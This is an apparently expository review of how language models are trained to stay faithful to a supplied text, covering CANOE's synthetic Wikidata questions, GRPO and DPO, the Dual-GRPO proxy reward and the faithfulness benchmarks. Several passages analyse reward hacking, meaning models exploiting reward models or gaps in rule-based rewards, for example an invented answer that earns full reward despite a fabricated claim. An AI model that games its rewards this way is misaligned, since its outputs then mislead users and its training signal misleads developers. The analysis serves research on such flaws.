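# Training language models to be faithful to a given text with synthetic questions and rule-based rewards

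## Faithfulness to a given text and the ways of training it

A language model often works from a supplied text, such as a contract to summarise, a patient's file, or pages that a search system has just fetched (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). An answer is contextually faithful if the supplied text supports everything in it. People who supply a document usually want this, because what the model learned in training may be out of date or concern some other case. Models are not reliably faithful, and several research groups now train them to be. One approach uses reinforcement learning, which makes well-scored behaviour more likely, and needs no human judge. Software generates questions whose answers it already has, and the model is rewarded when a simple rule finds its answer correct.

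Suppose a passage says only, "The Danube rises in the Black Forest and flows into the Black Sea," and the question is where the river ends. "In the Black Sea" is a faithful answer. "In the Adriatic" is unfaithful because it contradicts the passage. "In the Black Sea, after passing through four capital cities" is also unfaithful, even though it is true, because the passage doesn't mention capitals. Under the grading instructions in *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), a paper on detecting such errors, an answer also fails if it adds information to the context or contradicts it.

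### Factuality, and a second meaning of "faithful"

The remark about the capitals shows how faithfulness differs from factuality, which is truth about the world. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes hallucinations that contradict established knowledge from those that depart from the supplied context. An answer can also be faithful but false. If somebody alters the passage to say that the Danube flows into the Adriatic, "the Adriatic" becomes the faithful answer.

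*Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the CANOE training system, shows how far the two abilities can diverge. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 96.3% of school science questions correctly without a passage. When it was given a passage that argued for a wrong option, and that option counted as the expected answer, it scored 47.5%. The model had the facts, so the lower score reflects difficulty setting them aside rather than ignorance. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the figure is no guide to the best models of late 2026.

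Researchers also call a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer, "faithful" when it reflects the computation that led to the answer. A model might copy "the Adriatic" correctly from the passage, making its answer faithful to the context, but write unfaithful reasoning that played no part in producing that answer. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) call faithfulness of reasoning "a different behaviour" from following the context, and findings about one do not carry over to the other without further evidence.

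### Knowledge conflict and altered passages

A model's parametric knowledge is what it learned in training, stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A knowledge conflict arises when the supplied text contradicts this knowledge. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) names updated information as a common cause, where the retrieved page is current and the model's knowledge is out of date. In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) show the older model GPT-3.5 answering "Jack Dorsey" from its parametric knowledge, even though the passage it was given contradicted that answer.

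Supplied texts can also contradict one another. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) sorts such cases into six types, among them misinformation, facts from different dates and plain ambiguity, and finds that the seven models in its experiments still resolve them poorly. (The survey that *MillStone* (2025) summarises adds contradictions inside a model's own memory, which come to light when two phrasings of one question get different answers.)

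Conflicts between text and memory are common in ordinary data. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) describes finding them by asking the model each question without the document, then keeping the items where its answer disagrees with the real document. For the small model Llama 2 7B, this left 54% of the items in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and 82% of those in NewsQA, a set about news articles. For the larger Mixtral 8x7B, it left 39% and 78%. In most of these items, the model is presumably wrong and the document right.

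For a test, though, researchers mostly prefer a counterfactual context, a passage altered to state something false. When the passage about the Danube is accurate, a model that ignores it will still answer "the Black Sea" from memory, so the answer doesn't show whether the model used the passage. If the passage instead says that the Danube flows into the Adriatic, a model that follows it will give a different answer from one that relies on memory. Because the expected answer is false by design, a high score is evidence that the model follows its text, but not that it can tell a reliable text from an unreliable one.

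### Two sources of reward

To train a model by reinforcement learning, something has to score its answers. The established method begins with people. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe it, the model writes two answers to the same prompt and a human labeller marks the better one. These preference labels train a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual assumption is that the chance of a labeller preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

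$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A one-point lead means that labellers pick A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the network until its scores fit the labels as well as possible. The network can then replace the labellers and score any number of answers that no person has read.

The labels used to train a reward model can come from another model instead of people, so avoiding human labelling and avoiding a reward model are separate choices. For its reasoning model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek had one of its earlier models compare pairs of answers, four times per pair and with the order shuffled. DeepSeek trained the reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 such pairs, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

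A rule-based reward replaces the reward model with a fixed check. The simplest check is exact match (EM), which gives 1 if the answer is identical to a stored reference answer and 0 otherwise. In DeepSeek-R1's training, the reward was based on whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matched the known one, whether programs passed test cases, and whether the reply followed the required format. DeepSeek did not use reward models in this part of the training, partly because language models learn to exploit them.

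Rules suit short-form answers of a few words, but they cannot directly score long-form answers of full sentences or paragraphs. If the stored answer is "Adriatic Sea", exact match gives 0 to "The Danube flows into the Adriatic Sea." A looser rule that only checks whether the answer contains the stored words accepts that sentence, but it also accepts "The Danube does not flow into the Adriatic Sea." Neither rule can assess a three-paragraph summary. A training method built on rules therefore has to start from questions with short, known answers, as CANOE does with its 10,000 synthetic questions.

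### Imitation and preference pairs

Two other methods learn from a fixed set of answers and don't score any answers during training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model a prompt with a given answer and raises the probability of that answer, word by word. The model learns what to write from these examples, but the data doesn't mark what it should avoid.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, trains on pairs of a better answer $y_w$ and a worse answer $y_l$ to a prompt $x$. It keeps a frozen copy of the model from before training, the reference model $\pi_{ref}$, and minimises

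$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

averaged over the pairs. Here $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model under training gives to answer $y$, $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the formula for labellers' choices, and $\beta$ governs how closely the model stays to its frozen copy. In words, DPO makes the better answer likelier than it was and the worse answer less likely, and it pushes hardest on the pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round. The labels act on the model directly, without a separate reward model in between. Bi and colleagues adapted this to faithfulness and needed no labellers either. Their software filled in templates to produce a "faithful" answer that follows the altered passage and a "stubborn" one that follows the real facts.

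### How GRPO works

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, lets the model learn from its own attempts. ("Policy" is the field's word for the model under training.) For each question $q$ the model first writes a group of $G$ answers, $o_1$ to $o_G$, with enough randomness that they differ. R1's training used 16 answers per question, and Gupta and Gupta use 8. Something then scores each answer, which yields the rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$. The next step turns each reward into an advantage, its distance from the group's average in units of the group's spread:

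$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $s_r$ is their standard deviation.

Suppose a model answers the question about the altered Danube passage eight times. Two answers are "Adriatic Sea" and get a reward of 1, and six are "Black Sea" and get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. Dividing by the standard deviation makes rare outcomes count for more. If one of the eight answers were right, its advantage would be +2.65. If seven were right, each would get +0.38 and the wrong one would get −2.65. Every word in an answer receives the answer's advantage, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, so GRPO in this form doesn't identify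 which word earned the reward.

The model's parameters then move so as to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\left(w_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(w_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\right) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref}), \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i|q)}{\pi_{old}(o_i|q)}$$

averaged over the questions. The ratio $w_i$ compares the answer's probability now with its probability under $\pi_{old}$, the version of the model that wrote it. It starts at 1. Raising it for answers with a positive advantage increases the sum, and so does lowering it for answers with a negative one.

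Clipping keeps any one training step from changing the model too much. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, a right answer in the Danube example stops contributing to the update once it is 1.2 times as likely as before, and a wrong answer once it is 0.8 times as likely. The choice of $\varepsilon$ varies considerably in practice. *DeepSeek-R1* reports setting it to 10 in the first stage of training because a low value cut off the learning signal for too many words. At that setting, only an elevenfold rise in likelihood triggers clipping.

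The last term penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The reference is normally the model as it was before training, but DeepSeek replaced R1's reference with the latest version every 400 steps, which let the model change more than a fixed reference would have.

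When all eight answers earn the same reward, whether they are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that only the drift penalty then still acts on the model. The training in that paper skips such answers and updates the model only once it has a full batch of others. This is a problem for faithfulness when all eight answers are wrong. A model that answers "Black Sea" all eight times learns nothing from the group, and this will tend to happen on the questions where memory most strongly overrides the text. SFT and DPO avoid this problem because their faithful answers come from outside the model.

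### What GRPO removes and what the rule removes

GRPO simplifies proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning method. PPO also judges each answer against a baseline, but it gets the baseline by training an additional network, called the value network or critic, to predict how much reward an answer will earn. The critic is typically as large as the model itself, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). GRPO uses the group's average reward as the baseline instead, which saves the memory a critic would need.

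GRPO's formula does not depend on where the rewards come from. DeepSeek used two sources in the final stage of R1's training, when rules scored the mathematics, coding and logic problems and learned reward models scored general requests. Although GRPO removes the need for a value network, it is scoring with rules that removes the need for a reward model, and this would also be true with PPO.

Published accounts often credit GRPO with benefits that come from rule-based rewards. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) credits GRPO with removing the need for both a reward model and a value model. Si and colleagues list freedom from human preference data among GRPO's advantages over PPO, though later in the same passage they credit "rule-based GRPO", which is more accurate. The distinction matters when interpreting experiments, because a comparison between GRPO with a rule and PPO with a reward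 model changes both the algorithm and the source of the reward, and either could explain a difference in the results.

### The tests

Bi and colleagues built ConFiQA alongside their training method to measure whether a model follows a passage that contains planted falsehoods. It has three parts of 6,000 questions each. QA questions are about a single altered fact. MR (multi-hop reasoning) questions require following a chain of two to four facts, one of which is altered. MC (multi-conflicts) questions also require following a chain, but every fact in it is false. In one MC item, the passage makes the English footballer Bobby Moore an American and Željko Komšić the president of the United States, and the question is who heads the country of which Moore is a citizen. The answer according to the passage is Komšić, but a model that relies on memory answers Charles III.

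Scores on ConFiQA depend heavily on the prompt and the matching rule, so only scores from the same paper are safe to compare. In the QA part, Bi and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B gave the passage's answer 35.8% of the time, yet its exact-match score was 0.0, most likely because it replied in sentences. Si and colleagues report 69.7% and an exact match of 60.0 for the same model on the same part. For GPT-4o, Bi and colleagues report 12.1% and Si and colleagues report 52.2%. Different prompts probably explain much of the gap between the papers, and Bi and colleagues also reject any answer that mentions the original fact.

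FaithEval covers more kinds of unhelpful text. In about 2,400 items, the passage lacks the answer and the model should reply "unknown". In 1,500, two documents disagree and it should reply "conflict". In 1,000 multiple-choice science questions, the passage supports a false option and the model should choose it. A model that handles ordinary passages well may still fail these tests. Ming and colleagues found that Microsoft's Phi-3-medium answered 75.8% of questions correctly with the original passages, but only 7.4% when the answer was missing. Si and colleagues use only the multiple-choice part, so their FaithEval scores cover only counterfactual passages.

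*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts, to test whether an edit to a model's parameters had really changed a stored fact. Gupta and Gupta use it to test whether a model follows a given text. They first ask each question without a text and keep the items that the model answers correctly, which confirms that there is a memory to override. For a model of 1.5 billion parameters, this left 1,089 items. They then supply a passage with the false fact and record which answer appears in the reply. Their main measure, the update rate, is the number of replies with the passage's answer divided by the number with either that answer or the correct one.

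All of these have short expected answers. For long answers, many researchers use *MiniCheck* (2024), a 770-million-parameter model that takes a document and one sentence and marks the sentence as supported or unsupported. It matches the accuracy of the much larger GPT-4 at about one four-hundredth of the cost. MiniCheck is a trained network, so its scores are learned judgments that can be wrong, not the output of a rule. Si and colleagues count a whole answer as unfaithful if MiniCheck marks any statement in it as unsupported. MiniCheck checks only for support, so a sentence copied from the document should pass even if it does not answer the question.

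## Building 10,000 questions with checkable answers: the CANOE data

CANOE needs passages that a model can either follow or ignore, and questions about them whose answers a rule can check. Si and colleagues make both from Wikidata, a free, volunteer-edited database that stores each fact as a triple of head entity, relation and tail entity, such as (Super Mario, country of origin, Japan). GPT-4o uses the triple to write a passage about the head entity and a question whose answer is the tail. Since the answer is already known, nobody has to read the passage to check a reply.

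### From database to passage

Si and colleagues choose their facts much as Bi and colleagues did for ConFiQA. They collect entities from the 1,000 most-visited Wikipedia pages, by monthly views from 2016 to 2023, and keep the most popular entities. They reuse ConFiQA's 41 relations, which include capital, spouse, employer and record label. This gives 30,762 triples over 6,316 entities, and they draw triples from this set at random.

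Bi and colleagues wanted popular entities because models remember facts about them well. A false passage about a famous person is therefore good practice in training, because it contradicts something the model remembers firmly. But when the passage is true, the model could probably answer the question without reading it.

GPT-4o is instructed to describe the head entity in about 150 words and mention the tail and the relation "accurately". It then gets a separate prompt to write a question about the tail using the head and the relation. The passages therefore resemble short encyclopedia entries, with the answer among other facts about the entity.

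### One triple in four forms

The Super Mario triple could appear in any of the four types of question in the data.

Of the 10,000 samples, 2,000 are straightforward. In one of these, GPT-4o might describe the Super Mario games, their hero and their publisher, and mention that the series comes from Japan. The question is "What is the country of origin of Super Mario?" and the stored answer is "Japan".

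Another 2,000 samples are reasoning samples, for which the software links two to four triples into a chain. Adding (Japan, capital, Tokyo) gives a question such as "What is the capital of the country where Super Mario originated?", with "Tokyo" as the stored answer. Under the prompt's instructions, GPT-4o must not name Japan in the question, so the model being trained has to work out that step itself. GPT-4o must also write 150 words of passage per link in the chain.

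The 1,000 mixed samples combine the passages of up to three reasoning samples in random order. For example, the passage about Super Mario and Tokyo might appear next to one about an Indian film and the rupee, while the answer is still Tokyo. The extra passages are distractors, since they come from different triples and nothing in the recipe makes them disagree about the answer. Si and colleagues call this type "inconsistent context", which wrongly suggests that the passages contradict one another. The distraction is also fairly mild. Mixed samples have an average length of 421 (presumably in words), against 262 for a single reasoning sample, so the average mixture adds less than one passage of normal length.

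The remaining 5,000 samples are counterfactual. The software prompts GPT-4o for a different but similar real entity to replace the tail. For Japan, it might return South Korea. GPT-4o then receives (Super Mario, country of origin, South Korea) with the same prompts as before, and the stored answer becomes "South Korea". Si and colleagues make counterfactual versions of all three other types. They don't give the proportions, but the average length of the counterfactual samples (260.8) is close to that of the 5,000 true samples (263.6), which suggests the same mix of types.

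### Why half of the passages are false

False passages distinguish reading from recall in training, as they do in tests. With true passages alone, reinforcement learning would strengthen both equally. Over the whole set of true and false passages, a model that relied on memory could give the expected answer about half the time at best, while one that followed the text could in principle always give it. Si and colleagues also worry that a model trained on true passages might learn the facts in them and answer more accurately without getting better at using the text.

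The true half is probably useful too. If every passage contradicted the model's memorized answer, the model could do well by avoiding that answer and picking another name of the right kind.

### What each type contributes

To measure the effect of each type of sample, Si and colleagues retrained Llama 3 8B with that type replaced by an equal number of simpler samples. They replaced reasoning or mixed samples with straightforward ones, and counterfactual samples with true ones. All figures are percentages.

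| Training data | Short answers: exact match | Short answers: accuracy | Long answers: fully supported | Long answers: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four types | 67.7 | 73.1 | 74.6 | 79.7 |
| No reasoning samples | 63.7 | 69.4 | 71.7 | 75.3 |
| No mixed passages | 64.4 | 70.2 | 70.2 | 72.5 |
| No counterfactual passages | 62.6 | 67.8 | 69.7 | 73.7 |
| Model before training | 36.3 | 51.9 | 66.6 | 64.3 |

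Accuracy is the share of short answers that contain the reference answer. MiniCheck checks whether long answers are fully supported, and GPT-4o rates how readable and coherent they are.

Removing the counterfactual passages hurts short answers the most, lowering exact match by 5.1 points. But it also means replacing half of the data. Removing the mixed passages means replacing only a tenth, and exact match still falls by 3.3 points. Si and colleagues do not report repeating the training runs, so gaps of this size are weak evidence for ranking the types.

 

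A model trained only on true passages improves by 26.3 points in exact match, compared with 31.4 for the full set. Part of this gain comes from learning to answer in a few words, but accuracy, which does not require brevity, shows a similar pattern (15.9 points out of 21.2). Models may therefore use memory as a shortcut less than the argument for counterfactual data implies. The effect of removing false passages from training could be larger on tests that contain them, since these supply only three of the five short-answer scores in the averages. If the whole 5.1-point difference in exact match came from those three scores, they would drop by an average of 8.5 points each. Si and colleagues do not break the comparison down by test.

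Two of the five scores come from ConFiQA and its true-passage version, FiQA. Both use the same 41 relations and the same way of choosing entities as the training data, and their prompts are very similar. Si and colleagues do not report removing training triples that also occur in these tests, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with this kind of question.

They also varied the amount of data, again with Llama 3 8B. The average exact-match score over their 11 test sets rose with more samples and levelled off beyond about 10,000, although they expect that larger models may need more. One of their arguments for synthetic questions is that other faithfulness data is hard to scale. This result weakens that argument, because more CANOE data is easy to produce but did not help this model beyond that point. A likely reason is that further samples repeat the same relations and prompts,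 but they did not test this.

### What "without human annotation" covers

Si and colleagues describe the data as made "without human annotation". This is true in the narrow sense that nobody wrote or marked the 10,000 answers or compared pairs of replies. But volunteers had already entered the facts in Wikidata, and Bi and colleagues had picked the 41 relations by hand. The choice of relations largely determines how many questions have one clear answer.

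The method also depends on GPT-4o, a stronger model than the small ones Si and colleagues set out to improve. Small models are commonly trained on a large model's answers. Here, the model being trained reads GPT-4o's passages without learning to imitate them, but GPT-4o's mistakes still end up in the data.

### Does the stored answer fit the passage?

Si and colleagues use the tail of each triple as the answer "to ensure the correctness" of the data. This ensures that the answer matches the triple, but contextual faithfulness requires it to match the passage, and whether the triple is true hardly matters.

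This makes some known problems with such data less serious for CANOE. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) inspected over 1,000 question-answer pairs from 16 datasets built on databases of triples, and judged only 57% correct on average. One dataset gave Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016, as the current president of Peru. That error would do no harm in CANOE if the passage contained it too. Ambiguous questions are also common. An audit of 557 Wikidata questions about obscure subjects in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) led to 4 corrected facts and 64 reworded questions. In CANOE, the passage will often make clear which person or place a question refers to.

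Zhang and colleagues found other problems that also apply to CANOE. The dataset they examined listed only some of the right answers to certain questions, and exact-match scoring rejected "Federal Republic of Germany" when the stored answer was "Germany". CANOE's relations include spouse, genre and award received, which can all have more than one answer. A passage that has to mention one of a famous actor's awards may well mention others, but the reward accepts only the stored one.

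Bi and colleagues kept only one tail for each head and relation. Si and colleagues do not mention doing this, and it would not stop GPT-4o from adding a second award from memory. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) describes a stricter rule that excludes relations such as "has child". Questions with more than one valid answer are not rare in Wikidata. In *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs*, Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus (2025) ran a database query for each of their questions to find every valid answer, and found an average of 1.54 per training question.

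The counterfactual passages carry an additional risk because GPT-4o has to describe a famous subject while including a falsehood about it, and it may also state the true fact or cast doubt on the false one. To avoid this in ConFiQA, Bi and colleagues had GPT-4 write a true passage and then used software to swap the names. This reliably inserts the false fact but can damage the prose. In a passage about the Indian film *Gully Boy*, the swap produced "Set United States of America the streets of Mumbai", apparently because the software mistook the word "in" for an abbreviation of India. CANOE's passages should read better, but they are less certain to present the false fact consistently.

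Si and colleagues report no check that a passage contains its stored answer, and their 2026 AAAI version adds none. They write that they "finally keep" a certain number of samples of each type, but give no criterion for keeping them. A simple text search would have caught passages that omit the answer. Cattaneo and colleagues did filter their test questions. They gave the smaller model GPT-4o mini the relevant facts and kept only the questions it answered correctly twice, which removed 8 of 1,630. Such a filter would suit CANOE's true passages better than its false ones. On false passages, it would also discard questions that the checking model answered from memory, and those are good training material.

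The damage is probably limited. The largest model that Si and colleagues trained, with 14 billion parameters, gave the stored answer 83.5% of the time by the end of training, so perhaps a sixth of the samples at most were impossible to get right. When a false passage lacks its stored answer, all of the model's attempts will usually fail, and the group then provides no training signal for GRPO. A true passage that lacks its answer is worse, because the model can earn a reward by filling the gap from memory, which is the habit that the training should weaken. This should be uncommon, since GPT-4o was prompted to include the fact, which was true and well known.

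### What the questions leave out

The answers are all entities or similar short labels, such as a language or a genre. None of the 41 relations has a date, a quantity or a reason as its answer. Every question is meant to have an answer in its passage, so the model gets no practice in replying that the text doesn't contain one. FaithEval's "unknown" items test this ability.

The passages are short, and each sample has a single question with no earlier conversation. Si and colleagues list the lack of multi-turn and long-form samples as limitations, and they try to make up for the missing long-form samples with an additional reward. They report improvements on longer texts and on Chinese texts, so the benefit extends beyond questions like those in the training data.

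### Swapping names in existing questions: Faithfulness-QA

*Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) takes existing passages and questions and changes only a name. It uses SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and TriviaQA, which pairs trivia questions with longer documents. Software that recognises names, dates and numbers finds the answer in the passage, replaces it throughout with one of the same kind from a bank of 76,953 entities, and stores the replacement as the new answer. For example, the answer to "Which city does David Soul come from?" changes from Chicago to Amritsar.

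The process doesn't require a language model to write anything, and it takes about five and a half hours on one computer without a graphics processor. It turned 174,640 questions into 99,094 samples, roughly ten times as many as CANOE has. Most of the rejected questions had answers that the software did not recognise as named entities. The resulting set includes dates and numbers, which CANOE lacks. It still depends on human labour because its questions and answers come from older datasets that people helped to write.

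Each sample must pass six checks, including that the new name occurs in the altered passage and did not occur in the original. CANOE's pipeline lacks these text searches. Ju and colleagues then audited 200 samples, and all of them passed. This is little evidence of quality, because the audit mostly tested what the filters and the substitution already guaranteed, and it covered only the SQuAD half. Ju and colleagues call such checks "necessary but not sufficient", because the checks do not assess whether the text makes sense.

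The paper's examples show why that matters. The altered passage about David Soul gives his birthplace as "Amritsar, Illinois", and the Chicago White Sox become the Amritsar White Sox. In another example, from TriviaQA, the stored answer for the country that uses the rufiyaa is "Sri Lanka", but the altered passage as printed still names the Maldives. This may be an error in the paper rather than in the data. The software also doesn't change pronouns, so a passage can refer to a woman as "he" after a swap.

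Clumsy substitutions could teach a model to pick whatever doesn't belong, such as the planted name in "Amritsar, Illinois", instead of reading for the answer. Passages that GPT-4o writes around a false fact should contain fewer such clues. Ju and colleagues did not train a model on their data, so whether this makes a difference in practice is unknown.

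## Rewarding a long and a short answer together: CANOE's method and results

The CANOE questions have answers of a few words, but people who give a model a document often want a summary or an explanation. In early experiments, Si and colleagues found that models rewarded only for short answers copied fragments of the passage and lost the ability to write longer replies. Their solution, Dual-GRPO, keeps the GRPO algorithm but changes what it scores. The model answers each question twice, once in full sentences and once in a few words, and both answers count towards its reward.

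### Three rewards for one output

The training prompt tells the model to refer to the passage and then write its reasoning, a long answer and a short answer, each inside its own tags. For the question about Super Mario's country of origin, a good long answer is "Super Mario originated from Japan." and a good short one is "Japan". Software then gives the output three scores, each 0 or 1.

The accuracy reward depends on whether the short answer exactly matches the stored one, and the format reward depends on whether all the tags are in place. No such rule works for the long answer, so Si and colleagues test it indirectly with what they call a proxy reward. The software replaces the passage with the long answer and asks the model the same question again. If the model still gives the stored answer, the long answer scores 1.

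Let $c$ be the passage, $q$ the question, $\ell$ the long answer and $a$ the stored answer. Write $s(t, q)$ for the short answer that the model gives to the question after reading the text $t$, and let $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equal 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 when it is false. Then

$$R_{acc} = \mathbf{1}\{s(c, q) = a\} \qquad R_{proxy} = \mathbf{1}\{s(\ell, q) = a\}$$

$$R_{final} = R_{acc} + R_{proxy} + R_{format}$$

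The first two formulas differ only in the text that the model reads. The total, from 0 to 3, is the reward $r_i$, the only score GRPO uses to compute the advantage. An output with a correct short answer and a useless long one gets the same reward, 2, as an output with a wrong short answer and a useful long one.

Si and colleagues describe all three rewards as rule-based. This is only partly accurate for the proxy reward, because a language model has to read the long answer before exact match can be applied. That model is the one being trained, and it changes with every update, so the same long answer could score 1 at one stage and 0 at another.

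They trained Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, 7B and 14B, going through the 10,000 questions twice with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Each model wrote seven outputs per question on each pass, or 140,000 in total. The proxy reward requires a second reading for each output, which plain GRPO does not. The clipping threshold $\varepsilon$ was 0.2, and the weight $\beta$ of the drift penalty was 0.04.

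The models learned the format almost at once. By the end of training, Llama 3 8B earned the format reward 99.4% of the time, the accuracy reward 70.3% and the proxy reward 66.1%. Qwen2.5 7B earned them 99.9%, 64.1% and 63.4% of the time.

### Three outputs and their scores

Suppose the passage describes Super Mario as a series of games from Japan and doesn't mention sales. The three outputs below are invented and leave out the reasoning. Their proxy scores assume that the model reads each long answer correctly.

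| | Long answer | Short answer | Accuracy | Proxy | Format | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Super Mario originated from Japan. | Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | Super Mario originated from Japan. | The country is Japan | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | Super Mario originated from Japan, where the first game sold out in a day. | Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The passage supports everything in output B, but B loses a point because its short answer is wordy. Output C contains an invented claim about sales and gets full marks. If the model's seven outputs are four like A, one like B and two like C, the mean reward is 2.86 and the standard deviation is 0.35. Each output like A or C gets an advantage of +0.41, and B gets −2.45. The update therefore makes the invented claim slightly more likely and B much less likely.

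### What the proxy reward misses

When a long answer leads the model to the right short answer, this shows only that the long answer conveys one fact, and the passage may not support the rest. The model reads the long answer without the passage, and nothing in the reward compares the two texts. The test therefore doesn't establish Si and colleagues' claim that such a long answer "stays faithful to the context".

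A long answer that copies the whole passage would also earn the proxy reward, because the passage contains the answer. Such a copy is faithful but useless as a summary. A long answer consisting only of the word "Japan" would probably earn the reward too, since the reward does not depend on whether the answer is written in sentences. The prompt's request for complete sentences discourages one-word answers, as does the drift penalty, which keeps the model close to its original way of writing.

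The proxy reward has another gap when the passage is true. The model may already know where Super Mario comes from, so it could answer "Japan" after reading a long answer that never mentions the country. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026), Zhang, Peng and colleagues removed the key information from true passages in ConFiQA and told models to reply "I don't know" if the text was insufficient, but Llama 3.1 8B still answered 45.9% of the time. False passages close this gap in the reward. If the passage says Super Mario comes from South Korea, a model that relies on memory answers "Japan" and the long answer scores 0. The counterfactual half of the data therefore makes both the proxy reward and the accuracy reward stricter.

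Si and colleagues considered the risk of copying. In early experiments they added a reward based on the length of the long answer, and they report that it made no significant difference to task performance. They give no figures and do not describe the length rule. They also address only copying, and a limit on length would do little to prevent an invented clause like the one in output C, which adds few words.

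The CANOE paper also takes the gradual rise of the accuracy and proxy rewards during training as a sign that the models were not exploiting the rewards. This doesn't follow, because an output that exploits a gap in the reward rules also counts as a success and raises the same curve.

Such a gap does harm only if the model gains by exploiting it. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 4B with a reward for covering a list of points that a good answer should contain and no penalty for unsupported claims. The share of answers with no unsupported sentences fell from 21.4% to 9.7%, while the average number of factual sentences rose from 16 to 36. When they rewarded only the absence of unsupported claims, that share rose to 41.2%, but the answers covered less of what the question called for.

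Like the first of these rewards, CANOE's proxy reward does not check for unsupported claims, but it gives the model less incentive to write more. It depends on a single fact, so once the long answer contains that fact, further claims do not increase the reward. Outputs A and C get the same advantage, so training neither rewards nor penalises the invention. This may be why the CANOE models became more faithful in long answers, by the measures Si and colleagues used, even though training did not check those answers for unsupported claims.

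It is unclear how much the proxy reward contributes, because Si and colleagues compare Dual-GRPO with plain GRPO, which uses a different prompt and a different reward. They do not report a run that still asks for two answers and drops only the proxy reward.

### Results on 11 tasks

Si and colleagues tested the models on eight sets of short-answer questions and three tasks with long answers. ConFiQA, the multiple-choice part of FaithEval, and CNQ (2,773 questions adapted from Natural Questions) contain altered passages. FiQA has the same questions as ConFiQA but with true passages. The other four sets have 700 questions each and come from the FollowRAG benchmark. Their passages come from a search system, so they are often noisy and may not contain the answer. The long tasks are summarising BBC articles (XSum), rewriting text in simpler language (WikiLarge) and answering questions in two or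 three sentences (CLAPNQ).

With CANOE, the reported average exact match rose from 47.7 to 70.3 for Llama 3 8B, from 49.0 to 68.0 for Qwen2.5 7B and from 47.3 to 75.5 for Qwen2.5 14B. The name "average exact match" is misleading because only four of the eight scores in the average are exact-match scores. The four search-based sets count as one of the eight. The FaithEval score is the share of correct choices, and the score for each long task is the share of answers in which MiniCheck, the small checking model, classifies every statement as supported.

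The next table gives accuracy instead, which counts a short answer as correct if it contains the stored answer. The long tasks again use MiniCheck. The first three columns are all Llama 3 8B, and the second shows the model after SFT on the same 10,000 questions.

| Test | Untrained | SFT | CANOE | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA (altered passages) | 58.2 | 70.3 | 80.9 | 42.7 | 57.9 | 74.3 |
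| CNQ (altered) | 45.2 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 55.9 | 39.1 | 70.2 |
| FaithEval (altered) | 52.0 | 43.0 | 74.6 | 47.5 | 52.0 | 60.1 |
| FiQA (true) | 59.3 | 59.9 | 84.9 | 79.6 | 89.7 | 80.7 |
| Four search-based sets | 44.8 | 21.0 | 51.7 | 57.8 | 57.0 | 56.6 |
| XSum | 64.2 | 62.2 | 74.4 | 80.7 | 81.0 | 80.3 |
| WikiLarge | 77.1 | 74.2 | 84.4 | 88.1 | 88.1 | 83.0 |
| CLAPNQ | 58.5 | 55.3 | 64.9 | 70.3 | 68.0 | 73.5 |
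| Average | 57.4 | 56.4 | 73.6 | 65.3 | 66.6 | 72.3 |

The trained Llama improves on every test. Si and colleagues reproduced two earlier training methods, Context-DPO and SCOPE, on the same model, with average scores of 59.8 and 63.3.

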